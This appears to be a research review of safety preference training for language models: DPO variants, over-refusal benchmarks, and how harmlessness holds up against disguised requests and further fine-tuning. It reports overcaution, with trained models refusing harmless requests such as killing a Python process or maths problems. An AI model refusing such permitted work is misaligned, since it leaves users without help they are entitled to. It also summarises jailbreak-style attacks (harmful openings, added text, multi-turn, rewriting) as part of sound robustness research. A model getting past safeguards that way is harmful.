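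$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)} \left(\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)}{P(y_2 \succ y_1\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} e^{-C(s_1 - s_2)/\beta}$$

where $P$ is the probability that annotators find one answer more helpful than the other. In the three-answer example with $C$ at 5, the ratio of harmful instructions to safe advice is (0.20 / 0.30) × $e$ × $e^{-5}$, or about 0.012. The harmful instructions would make up less than 1% of answers.

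BSO (Bregman Safety Optimization) trains the chatbot to match this ratio. It measures the mismatch with a Bregman divergence, a type of distance built from a convex function, and each choice of function gives a different training loss. The function for logistic regression gives SafeDPO's loss. Under BSO, the margin in that loss is $C$, the penalty for an unsafe answer.

However, the derivation applies to pairs in the annotators' original order. Annotators sometimes preferred the harmful answer for its helpfulness and sometimes preferred the safe one, and $C$ determines how large the final gap should be. After swapping, the safe answer is always preferred, and the ideal gap is infinite whatever $C$ is. Nguyen and colleagues swap and discard pairs just as SafeDPO does, because a large $C$ makes training unstable. In their practical method, $C$ therefore no longer has the exact meaning it had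 in the derivation, and they choose its value by experiment.

The recommended version of BSO also puts much more weight on mixed pairs. SafeDPO's weight on a pair can't exceed 1, but BSO's has no upper limit. With the published settings, a mixed pair has an initial weight of about $10^{15}$, compared with 0.5 for a pair of safe answers. Training limits the size of each update, so this weight doesn't cause an equally large change in the model, but mixed pairs would still far outweigh the others early in training.

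Nguyen and colleagues tested BSO on Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.2-3B with the same dataset and scoring models as Kim and colleagues. BSO beat SafeDPO on both helpfulness and safety, and did so again when DeepSeek-V4 judged the Llama models. But it isn't clear that the comparison was fair. The researchers tried eight values of $C$ and six of a second setting on the Qwen model, but they don't report the margin they used for SafeDPO or any repeated runs. Even at its best setting, BSO was only slightly safer than SafeDPO on that model. To show a real improvement, they would need to tune both methods equally and repeat the training.

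### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

Neither SafeDPO nor BSO uses PKU-SafeRLHF's severity levels, so both treat help with an online prank the same as help with an attack on a power grid. BFPO uses helpfulness as a rough substitute for severity. This makes sense for instructions, where a more helpful plan is more dangerous, but less so for hate speech, where a crude insult may be unhelpful and very hurtful.

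Degrees of harm seemed to matter in Safe RLHF, where replacing the cost model with an ordinary safety classifier worked poorly. But reinforcement learning has to compare the chatbot's own answers, which may all be unsafe, whereas in DPO a pair with one safe and one unsafe answer already gives the chatbot a safe answer to move towards.

Harmlessness rankings might even make a model less safe under DPO, because training it to prefer the milder of two unsafe answers can make that answer more likely. Kim and colleagues' results are consistent with this. With the same margin of 10, 94% of answers were safe after DPO on harmlessness rankings, compared with 97% after SafeDPO. But the two methods also treated pairs of safe answers differently, so the experiment doesn't show whether the unsafe pairs caused the gap.

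Yes-or-no labels are also cheaper to collect and more consistent than rankings. BeaverTails annotators agreed on 82% of safety labels but only 61% of harmlessness rankings. However, SafeDPO treats every label as correct. If one label in ten is wrong, as the 82% roughly implies, and errors are independent, then in 9% of pairs with two safe answers, only the more helpful one would be labelled unsafe. SafeDPO would then train the chatbot to avoid it. Taking the majority of three labels would reduce that share to less than 3%.

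Like the labels, the usual measures of success don't show how severe each unsafe answer is. A reader can't tell from the share of safe answers or the average cost whether SafeDPO's 25 flagged answers were mild insults or bomb instructions. A developer worried about rare but severe harm would need to count those cases separately.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that some kinds of harm may need graded labels. Their formula could accommodate these, since $s$ could be 1, 2 or 3 for minor, moderate and severe harm. Pairs of unsafe answers would then be informative whenever their levels differed, if the developer kept those pairs. Researchers could use the existing labels in PKU-SafeRLHF to train the same model with the same loss on binary and graded labels separately, then compare how often each version gives severely harmful answers.

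## How much over-refusal and lost ability does harmlessness training cause?

Harmlessness training can cause a lot of over-refusal. In experiments by Cherednichenko and Klypa on eight models, DPO with PKU-SafeRLHF data cut unsafe answers to harmful prompts from about 40% to 5%, but raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts that sound dangerous from about 2% to 32%. Other training losses and better-chosen data can reduce this over-refusal considerably.

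### Two error rates

Researchers measure harmful compliance on harmful prompts and over-refusal on harmless look-alikes, which share words or topics with harmful requests.

Suppose model A answers 2% of harmful prompts unsafely and refuses 40% of harmless look-alikes, while model B answers 6% unsafely and refuses 4%. A test of only harmful prompts would rank A first, while a test of only look-alikes would rank B first but give a perfect score to a model that never refused anything. An operator also has to consider how often each kind of request arrives. If 10,000 requests included 100 harmful ones and 500 look-alikes, A would give 2 unsafe answers and refuse 200 look-alikes, while B would give 6 and refuse 20.

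The two rates together can also show whether a model is cautious or good at telling requests apart. In a simple picture from signal detection theory, the model gives each prompt a danger score and refuses when the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer over-refusals but more harmful compliance. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow normal distributions with the same spread, the distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is

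$$D = \Phi^{-1}(1 - \text{harmful compliance}) + \Phi^{-1}(1 - \text{over-refusal})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This gives 2.3 for A and 3.3 for B. If A's developers raised its threshold until it matched B's 6% harmful compliance, A would still refuse about 23% of look-alikes. So B isn't just more permissive than A, because it also separates the two kinds of prompt better.

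The evaluation of Safe RLHF doesn't measure how often the chatbot refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Dai and colleagues took their prompts from categories of harm, open-source collections and red-team attacks. On such prompts, a more helpful answer may just be a better-explained refusal, so the gains in helpfulness don't show whether the chatbot over-refuses. Testing it on ordinary requests wouldn't show this either, because a model that plans a holiday well may still refuse to explain how to kill a Python process.

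### XSTest and OR-Bench

XSTest contains 250 safe prompts of ten kinds and 200 unsafe ones. Some of the safe prompts use a violent word in a harmless sense, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) quotes Llama 2 declining to harm "any living being, including a Python process". The unsafe prompts are similar in form, so a model can't do well on the whole test by reacting to single words. But 250 prompts give only a rough estimate. If a model's true over-refusal rate is 5%, chance could move the measured rate by almost three percentage points in either direction.

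OR-Bench is much larger than XSTest, with about 80,000 harmless prompts that models often refuse, in ten categories. It also has a smaller set of toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything. OR-Bench generated its prompts automatically, so some are less clearly harmless than those in XSTest. One is a request for the steps to create "a harmless virtual virus for educational purposes". A DPO-trained model refused and called this illegal. The refusal was probably too cautious, but the word "harmless" in a request doesn't prove what the user intends.

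Many researchers use only a hard subset of OR-Bench, about 1,300 prompts that strong models still wrongly refuse. This makes differences between training methods easier to see but overstates how often ordinary users would be refused.

### Do the two errors move together?

Al Hasan and Biswas measured both errors in 21 open models, although their full results list 22. They used XSTest, OR-Bench, a collection of statements about minorities called ToxiGen, and BOLD, a set of mostly harmless prompts drawn from Wikipedia. Two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, sorted more than 7 million replies into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers. These are some of the results on OR-Bench, according to the Llama judge:

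| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across all the models, the correlation between the two errors was −0.03, and the researchers conclude that the errors are effectively independent. This result depends heavily on Airavata, an Indian model that did badly on both. Without it, the correlation in their published figures is about −0.38, a modest tendency for models that refuse more to comply with less harm, though with so few models this could be chance. The individual cases are more informative than either correlation. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, so even a 7B model can have a low rate of one error without a high rate of the other.

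The audit compares finished models that differ in data, size and training, so it can't show how much over-refusal harmlessness training added to any of them. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that a developer's training objectives matter more than architecture, because models from the same family behaved alike. But their statistical test of this was inconclusive, and the Llama family varied a lot. The 8B model's over-refusal on OR-Bench fell by two thirds from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, while its harmful compliance hardly changed.

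The published XSTest percentages need correcting. They are all multiples of 1/450, so the researchers apparently divided by all 450 prompts instead of by the 250 safe or 200 unsafe ones. If so, Llama-3-8B refused 7.6% of the safe prompts, not 4.2%, and DeepSeek-R1-7B gave unsafe answers to 28% of the unsafe prompts, not 12.4%.

The over-refusal rates from the two judges had a correlation of 0.99, but their harmful-compliance rates had one of only 0.36. The judges disagreed most over answers that combined a warning with some help. One of the researchers checked 50 disagreements by hand and reports agreeing with the Llama judge in 94% of cases and the Qwen judge in 82%. These figures total far more than 100%, so the judges' verdicts must have matched in many of these cases under the labels used for the check. Those disagreements may have been about whether a safe reply counted as a refusal.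 Both judges were also among the models tested, so each graded its own answers.

Over-refusal also varied with the demographic group a prompt mentioned, much as Chehbouni and colleagues had found for models trained on Anthropic's data. On ToxiGen, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those about Jewish people.

### Changing only the training loss

Cherednichenko and Klypa's experiments give a better idea of what training itself does. They took the base versions of eight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and taught them to follow instructions with Stanford's Alpaca data. They then trained each model on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K with several losses, including Suan, which they designed to avoid two weaknesses of DPO.

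DPO's loss depends on how much the gap in log-probability between two answers has changed from the reference model. At the start of training, no gap has changed, so DPO gives every pair equal weight, even if the model already strongly favours the safe answer. The loss also does not depend on whether each answer becomes more or less likely on its own. If the preferred answer becomes 10 times less likely and the rejected one 1,000 times less likely, the loss falls as much as if the preferred answer had become 100 times more likely and the rejected one had not changed.

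Preference training can make the preferred answer less likely, which researchers call likelihood displacement. The lost probability has to go to other, unlabelled text, which could include needless refusals or nonsense. When Cherednichenko and Klypa trained Gemma 2 with DPO and SafeDPO, both methods made the preferred answers much less likely.

Suan minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} + \tau\right) + \beta\left[\log\cosh\frac{h_\theta(y_w)}{2} + \log\cosh\frac{h_\theta(y_l)}{2}\right]$$

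averaged over the pairs, with $\tau = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The first term depends on which answer the model favours now. If the preferred answer is already 100 times likelier than the rejected one, the push is about 0.4% of its maximum, and if it is 100 times less likely, the push is about 97%. SafeDPO subtracts its margin, which prolongs training on a pair, but Suan adds $\tau$, so the push fades sooner.

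The second term pulls each answer's probability back toward its value in the reference model. This pull is at most a twentieth of the first term's maximum push, so it has little effect while the model ranks a pair wrongly. Once the preferred answer is about seven times more likely than the rejected one, the pull can exceed the push.

Suan's first term compares the probabilities of whole answers, which shrink with every added token. A short refusal is usually far likelier than a long criminal plan, so such a pair has almost no effect on training. Suan therefore learns mainly from pairs whose safe answer is longer, which may partly explain why it causes fewer needless refusals. A length-adjusted version would test this.

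The table gives averages over the eight models. HarmBench measures harmful compliance, an automatic judge scores helpfulness on ordinary requests from 1 to 5, and MMLU tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

| Training | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench (hard) | Helpfulness | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 39.6% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.3 | 59.0% |
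| DPO | 4.8% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.9 | 54.6% |
| IPO | 26.3% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 4.3 | 58.3% |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 3.2 | 49.9% |
| Suan | 11.6% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.4 | 57.7% |

Suan's models gave harmful answers more often than DPO's in 31 of 32 comparisons and more often than SafeDPO's in all 32, although the paper claims superior safety for Suan. Suan does offer a better balance between safety and over-refusal. It refused about as few harmless prompts as IPO and gave harmful answers less than half as often.

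On HarmBench and OR-Bench, the distance $D$ from the threshold picture was 2.3 before preference training, 2.1 after DPO, 2.4 after IPO, 2.5 after SafeDPO and 2.9 after Suan. DPO, IPO and SafeDPO mostly made the models refuse more readily, without making them much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If the DPO models' threshold were raised until they complied with harmful requests as often as the Suan models, they would still refuse about 17% of the look-alikes. These figures are rough because they come from averages over eight models and assume normal distributions.

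The comparison also favours Suan in some ways. Cherednichenko and Klypa chose Suan's settings partly by its results on XSTest and two of the other tests, while the competing methods ran with their published defaults. Those defaults may not have suited this experiment, in which the researchers compressed the models and trained only a small set of added weights. This could help explain why SafeDPO gave such unhelpful answers here, even though Kim and colleagues' annotators had found it about as helpful as Safe RLHF. The researchers did try other values of $\beta$ on Llama 3.1, and Suan remained more helpful and refused less than DPO or SafeDPO.

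The second set of results, for models trained on Anthropic's data, has a more serious problem. All 32 helpfulness scores equal the corresponding PKU-SafeRLHF scores multiplied by a constant for each method: 0.88 for DPO, 0.90 for IPO, 0.84 for SafeDPO and 0.92 for Suan. Separate training runs would almost never produce such exact ratios, so these scores can't count as independent measurements. Another group should repeat the main experiment before developers rely on it.

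### What happens to general ability?

In the same experiments, the average MMLU score fell by 4.4 points after DPO, 9.0 after SafeDPO and 1.3 after Suan. The losses varied widely between models. SafeDPO cut Gemma 2's score from 64% to 33% but left Qwen 3's almost unchanged. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Suan did no better than DPO. The average score was 72.7% before preference training, 71.7% after DPO and 71.5% after Suan.

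A model's score can fall without the model losing knowledge. DPO reduced DeepSeek-7B's MMLU score from 31% to 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that scores this low has probably stopped answering in the expected format or started refusing.

Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, also found that safety training reduced general ability, especially in mathematics. They trained Falcon 11B, a model from their own institute in Abu Dhabi, on filtered PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with a range of preference losses, including DPO, IPO and KTO. The model's overall safety score rose from 57.64% to 99.90%.

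The safety score doesn't measure over-refusal. Alami and colleagues counted every reply as safe unless an automatic classifier placed it in one of six categories of harm, so a refusal or nonsense would count as safe.

They recommend noise contrastive alignment (NCA) as the best balance between safety and ability. Like Suan, NCA accounts for how far each answer's own probability has moved from the reference model. That two groups arrived at a similar remedy gives some support to the idea that likelihood displacement causes part of the damage, but neither group isolated its effect from the other differences between the losses.

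Safety training can hurt performance on mathematics even though safety data contains little mathematics. One possible reason is that the model refuses to attempt the problems.

### Harmless words as cues to refuse

One version of Llama 3 refused none of a set of school maths problems before safety training and 96% of them afterwards. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained the model to refuse harmful requests and mixed in about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca to keep it helpful.

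One explanation for over-refusal is that harmful requests also contain harmless phrases. A user might write, "Can you help me create a fake testimonial video?" Only the deception is harmful, but training the model to refuse this request also links "can you help me" and "create a video" with refusal. If the model rarely sees these phrases in requests it should answer, it may not learn that the deception is the reason to refuse.

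To test the idea, the researchers asked GPT-4o to remove the harm from each training request and keep the rest. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents from it legally. GPT-4o also wrote three more versions, each less similar to the original than the last. A Llama 3 model trained only on refusals rejected all of the cleaned-up requests and 96% of the least similar versions. When the researchers gave ordinary instructions most of the weight in training, the model still rejected 71% of the cleaned-up requests and 45% of the least similar versions.

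Refusals became less common as the wording moved away from the training data, as the explanation predicts. In another model, Llama 2, the harmless requests it refused also had internal representations closer to those of the cleaned-up training requests than the ones it answered did. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that the similarity caused the refusals.

As a remedy, Xue and colleagues replaced the 22,000 Alpaca instructions with 248 harmless examples based on the cleaned-up requests. The table shows the share of each kind of prompt that Llama 3 refused.

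| Training | School maths | Hard OR-Bench look-alikes | Harmful prompts (SORRY-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 17% | 14% |
| Refusals and Alpaca | 96% | 99.9% | 99% |
| Refusals and matched examples | 1% | 59% | 92% |

The starting "uncensored" model refused harmful prompts no more often than harmless look-alikes. After training with Alpaca as the harmless data, it refused nearly all of both. Training with the matched examples made it much better at distinguishing the two, even though those examples were outnumbered almost 90 to 1. But it still refused well over half of the look-alikes, and it answered 8% of the harmful prompts, compared with 1% after the Alpaca training.

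Under reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward, by contrast, the model trained with Alpaca data still answered all the maths problems but refused 98% of the hard look-alikes. The matched examples lowered this to 57%, while the share of harmful prompts it answered rose from 8% to 25%. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases and counted any other reply to a harmful prompt as a successful attack, so some of the replies they counted may have been useless to an attacker.

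None of this training used preference pairs, but models trained on the university datasets could also learn the wrong cues. For example, PKU-SafeRLHF includes a question about dumping industrial wastewater. Unless harmless questions on the same subject balance it, a model may learn to refuse questions because they mention wastewater.

### When correct examples aren't enough

A model may still refuse harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, even after a developer adds such prompts with helpful answers to its training data. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) explain this in terms of gradients, which are the directions in which each example would change the model's parameters.

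Refusals tend to resemble one another, so harmful examples produce similar gradients that add up. Helpful answers to look-alikes are more varied, and their gradients point in many directions. For one look-alike prompt, let $m$ be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of the helpful answer. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the harmful examples changes it by about

$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\big(g_{\text{refuse}}\cdot\bar g - g_{\text{help}}\cdot\bar g\big)$$

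where $\bar g$ is the average gradient of the harmful examples. The other two are the gradients that would train the model to refuse this prompt or to answer it helpfully. A dot product is large when two gradients point the same way. If the two products were 0.6 and 0.2, learning to refuse harmful prompts would also make the model likelier to refuse the look-alike.

Chen and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the harmful gradients were more similar to the refusal gradients than to the helpful ones. In their plots of the model's internal representations of the prompts, harmful prompts and look-alikes formed distinct groups at the 13th of 32 layers but overlapped more in later layers. These plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, so the groups might remain separate in ways the plots don't show.

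Their remedy, GOAL, finds the ten main directions in the harmful gradients and removes them from the updates for look-alikes. A second loss term keeps the representations of the two kinds of prompt apart. GOAL leaves the harmful examples' gradients unchanged, so the model still learns to refuse real harm. The pull toward refusal in the formula therefore remains, and GOAL only stops the look-alike updates from adding to it.

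The researchers trained three chat models on just 500 examples: 200 harmful, 200 ordinary and 100 look-alikes. This table shows the share of hard OR-Bench prompts, held back from training, that each model answered:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 26% | 66% | 77% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 20% | 59% | 73% |
| Gemma-7B | 62% | 58% | 70% |

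For the two Llama models, about three quarters of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning on the 500 examples. Both stayed about as safe as before on a standard set of 100 harmful requests, and their general ability barely changed. For Gemma, ordinary fine-tuning didn't help on this test, so the method mattered more.

Half of the look-alike prompts used in training came from OR-Bench and a quarter from XSTest, which makes both tests easier. But the improvement carried over to OKTest, which the researchers hadn't trained on. Llama-2-7B-Chat originally answered 76% of OKTest's prompts, compared with 92% after ordinary fine-tuning and 97% after GOAL.

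Measured refusal rates depend heavily on how researchers identify a refusal. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to judge replies and found that Llama-2-7B-Chat, before any new training, failed to answer 74% of the prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset. Xue and colleagues searched for stock phrases instead and counted refusals from the same model on only 5% of that subset. Comparisons within one paper are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between papers.

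Chen and colleagues studied fine-tuning on example answers, not preference training, and they don't claim that gradients are the only cause of over-refusal. The gradients from harmful examples might be less alike in DPO, because DPO also pushes the model away from the rejected answer and the safe answers in PKU-SafeRLHF vary more than stock refusals do. Researchers could check this by measuring the gradients during DPO.

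### Is the trade-off inherent?

Most of the over-refusal in these experiments doesn't seem necessary for safety, since a few hundred well-chosen examples removed so much of it. In the Llama 2 experiments, including 100 look-alikes in a set of 500 examples made the models far more willing to answer, with little or no loss of safety.

The constrained methods in earlier sections can't correct this problem by themselves. A refusal easily satisfies a limit on harm, so only the reward for helpfulness discourages the model from refusing too often. That reward can reduce refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones only if the training prompts include such requests. Lowering the multiplier once the limit is met should help, but it affects how readily the model refuses more than how well it distinguishes harmless requests from harmful ones. Nobody in the work described here has trained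 Safe RLHF with and without matched look-alikes and measured how often each model refuses harmless requests and complies with harmful ones. The experiments in this section use models with at most 13 billion parameters, and larger models may distinguish the two kinds of request more easily.

Some of the trade-off would remain even with perfect data. A worried parent and a person planning self-harm can both ask, in the same words, how much of a medicine is dangerous. If the model sees only the question, it has to treat them alike. But it can give an answer between full detail and refusal, by explaining the warning signs of an overdose, saying where to get help and leaving out details that would mainly serve someone planning harm. BeaverTails already ranks answers like this above bare refusals for harmlessness, so developers could use similar rankings for ambiguous questions.

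## Does the learned harmlessness survive rewording and further fine-tuning?

Learned harmlessness often carries over to new, plainly worded requests. It carries over less reliably to disguised requests and survives later training on ordinary data poorly. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO on pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. The model then gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.1% of plainly worded harmful requests, but to 75% of them after further fine-tuning on Alpaca's everyday instructions.

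To check whether a model learned more than its training examples, researchers give it plainly worded harmful requests it hasn't seen before. They also disguise the same requests by putting them inside a story, spreading them over a long conversation, or adding text that makes the model more likely to comply. To check whether the harmlessness survives further training, they fine-tune the model on harmless data and then repeat the plain requests. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

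### Plain requests

Results on plain requests depend heavily on the starting model. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues tested models on AdvBench, a public set of about 500 harmful instructions. After DPO on the same kind of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, 0.06% of Mistral's answers were harmful, compared with 7.6% of Vicuna's and 66% of Alpaca-7B's.

*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) also trained models with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF and tested them on AdvBench, but started from base models. After DPO, 45% of Mistral's answers were safe, compared with 78% of Llama 3's. POET, a modified training method, raised these figures to 82% and 87%. The researchers attribute the gain to safe and unsafe answers usually diverging in their first few words.

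### How the loss can fall while harm increases

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two answers, so likelihood displacement can shift probability from refusals to harmful replies. Suppose a model has three possible replies to a harmful request, and a training pair prefers one refusal to another. The table shows two possible results of training, with $\beta = 0.1$.

| | Before | Good result | Bad result |
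|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred refusal | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Rejected refusal | 0.40 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Harmful instructions | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

In both results, the preferred refusal is about 100 times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss is the same. The harmful instructions aren't in the pair, so the loss doesn't limit their probability.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintentional Unalignment* that training chatbots with DPO to refuse more harmful requests can make them refuse fewer. They trained two chatbots that already refused most such requests, using preference pairs drawn from the chatbots' own answers. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on held-out prompts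 fell by similar amounts.

A simpler experiment helps explain why. When Razin and colleagues trained models to answer "No" rather than "Never", the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply. A model represents each word as a vector, and training on a one-word pair moves the model along the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. If these vectors were points on a line, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5, then "No" minus "Never" would be 0.5, which points towards "Yes".

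The risk is greatest when the model represents the two answers in a pair similarly. Razin and colleagues designed a score for this similarity and trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, which prevented the fall in refusals. This filtering also raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised loss on the preferred answers did.

Both answers were safe in 83% of the third-round Safe RLHF pairs, and such pairs may make safety training less effective. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives some support for this concern. It reports that DPO produced a much safer model on Safe RLHF data after all pairs whose two answers had the same safety label were removed. SafeDPO removes pairs of unsafe answers but keeps pairs of safe ones, so it addresses only part of the problem.

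In the same study, fine-tuning on safe answers before DPO also raised the safety rate by 16.4%. Repeating DPO on newly written answers, labelled by a reward model, made the model about as safe as one trained with PPO. New answers probably help because a harmful reply that has become more likely can appear in the next round's pairs and be labelled the worse answer.

Researchers are still looking for remedies. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) proposes trying small changes to the model and favouring those that make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, checking each probability separately.

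### Training the refusal directly

*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) identifies another weakness in DPO, which stops pushing the safe and harmful answers apart too early. With $\beta$ at 0.5, as in the paper's experiments, the push on a pair falls to 1% of its maximum once the safe answer has become 10,000 times likelier relative to the harmful one. For a harmful answer of 60 tokens, lowering each token's probability by about 14% is enough to produce that change. The safe answer may be no likelier than before, and a slightly different harmful answer may still be likely.

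The researchers, at the University of California, Berkeley, split the task into two training goals. Their method, dual-objective optimization for refusal (DOOR), minimises

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y_s \mid x, \text{start of } y_h) \;-\; \frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(-\beta\, h_\theta(y_h)\big)$$

averaged over prompts, where $y_s$ is the safe answer and $y_h$ the harmful one. The first term trains the model to give the safe answer even after the opening words of the harmful answer. The second lowers the harmful answer's probability compared with the reference model.

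Unlike DPO's loss, the first term depends on the absolute probability of the safe answer. In the three-reply example, the term would be 0.24 for the good result and 1.61 for the bad one if we leave out the harmful opening.

A version called W-DOOR also gives more weight to words that matter for refusing, such as "cannot". It finds them by comparing each word's probability under a DPO-trained model with its probability under the reference model. The weight is the fifth root of the ratio, so a word that is 32 times as likely under the DPO model counts twice as much in training.

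Zhao, Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-It on about 400 safety pairs and 400 ordinary Alpaca examples. The table shows how often disguised requests succeeded, listing Llama first and Gemma second. "Supervised refusals" means training on safe answers after harmful openings, without DOOR's second term.

| Training | Harmful opening supplied | Computer-generated text added | Several turns |
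|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% / 34.6% | 30.7% / 19.0% | 52.1% / 55.4% |
| Supervised refusals | 7.1% / 1.0% | 14.3% / 15.6% | 51.1% / 50.5% |
| DPO | 21.0% / 6.0% | 13.3% / 14.8% | 52.1% / 44.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% / 0.9% | 9.3% / 10.6% | 48.9% / 52.5% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% / 0.5% | 9.3% / 10.3% | 44.7% / 34.7% |

W-DOOR did best against harmful openings, followed by DOOR, but both had trained on examples of them. Supervised training on refusals did almost as well, so most of this gain comes from the examples rather than from combining two goals. The added-text attack is a fairer test because DOOR hadn't trained on it, and the second goal does seem to help there. However, the added text was designed to work against the original models, and an attacker who targeted the trained ones might succeed more often.

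Attacks in long conversations remained a problem. W-DOOR lowered the attack success rate on Llama by only seven percentage points in a test of fewer than 100 conversations, and DOOR did worse than DPO on Gemma. The researchers suggest the lack of multi-turn training examples as one reason.

The methods reduced general ability only slightly. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, Gemma scored 53.6% before training, 50.7% after W-DOOR and 47.8% after DPO. The effect on over-refusal is less clear, because the reported XSTest refusal rates, all about 40% to 46% even before training, may include refusals of unsafe prompts. A model that refused all 200 unsafe prompts and none of the 250 safe ones would refuse 44% of the full test.

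The probabilities also support the diagnosis of DPO. After a harmful opening, the DPO models assigned the words of safe answers an even lower probability than the original models did. The training pairs already contrasted a safe answer with a clearly harmful one, so removing pairs with similar answers may not solve the whole problem.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reports that DPO can make preferred and rejected answers harder to separate in a model's internal representations, whereas KTO better preserves the distinction. According to the paper, a model changed by DPO in this way could behave well in ordinary tests and still be vulnerable to disguised requests. That link is plausible, but a change in representations doesn't by itself show that an attack would work.

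### Do models learn the two answers unequally?

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, blame a different imbalance. They argue that a model often understands one answer in a pair better than the other, and that DPO then overfits to the better-understood answer instead of learning why people prefer one to the other.

They measure understanding by mutual information, or how much the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about the words of an answer:

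$$I(x,y) = H(y) - H(y\mid x)$$

Here $H(y)$ is the average uncertainty per token without the prompt, and $H(y\mid x)$ is the average with it. The Beihang University researchers found differences in both directions in PKU-SafeRLHF. For harmful prompts, mutual information was generally higher for the safe answer, perhaps because cautious answers are more predictable.

To test whether this matters, they split the training data at the median difference and trained models on each half with ordinary DPO. Mistral learned to separate the answers more widely on the unbalanced half, but its safety scores were 1.3 to 4 points higher after training on the balanced half. The result fits their explanation, though the differences are small.

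Balanced DPO (B-DPO) multiplies $h_\theta(y_w)$ in the DPO loss by $\lambda_w$ and $h_\theta(y_l)$ by $\lambda_l$:

$$\lambda_w = \frac{2\, I(x,y_l)^{1.5}}{I(x,y_w)^{1.5} + I(x,y_l)^{1.5}}, \qquad \lambda_l = 2 - \lambda_w$$

If the preferred answer has twice the mutual information of the rejected one, $\lambda_w$ is 0.52 and $\lambda_l$ is 1.48. Another factor keeps the overall strength of each update the same as in DPO.

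The researchers trained three 7-billion-parameter models on 20,000 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, half of them with harmful prompts. The table gives the percentage of safe answers to plain requests from the StrongReject test, requests with computer-generated text added, and requests that another language model rewrote repeatedly to get past refusals.

| Model and request | Before | DPO | SafeDPO | B-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
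| Qwen2, plain | 80.5 | 84.0 | 86.5 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2, added text | 97.4 | 93.5 | 90.9 | 98.6 |
| Qwen2, rewritten | 58 | 76 | 68 | 80 |
| Mistral, plain | 47.1 | 70.3 | 72.2 | 73.5 |
| Mistral, added text | 77.0 | 65.3 | 46.7 | 81.8 |
| Mistral, rewritten | 32 | 72 | 78 | 80 |
| Vicuna, plain | 67.5 | 78.9 | 80.5 | 85.6 |
| Vicuna, added text | 75.4 | 90.5 | 79.2 | 90.9 |
| Vicuna, rewritten | 44 | 56 | 52 | 58 |

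Mistral's results show that learned harmlessness can be narrow. SafeDPO raised the model's share of safe answers to plain requests from 47% to 72%, but lowered it from 77% to 47% when text was added to the requests. Ordinary DPO had the same problem to a lesser degree. Testing only plain requests would have missed the decline.

B-DPO had the highest score in every row, but some of its leads are tiny. The rewriting test used 50 requests, so B-DPO's two-point lead over DPO on Vicuna comes from a single request. The larger gains, such as those on Qwen2's plain requests and Mistral's added-text requests, are more convincing. Repeated training runs would show how much the results vary by chance.

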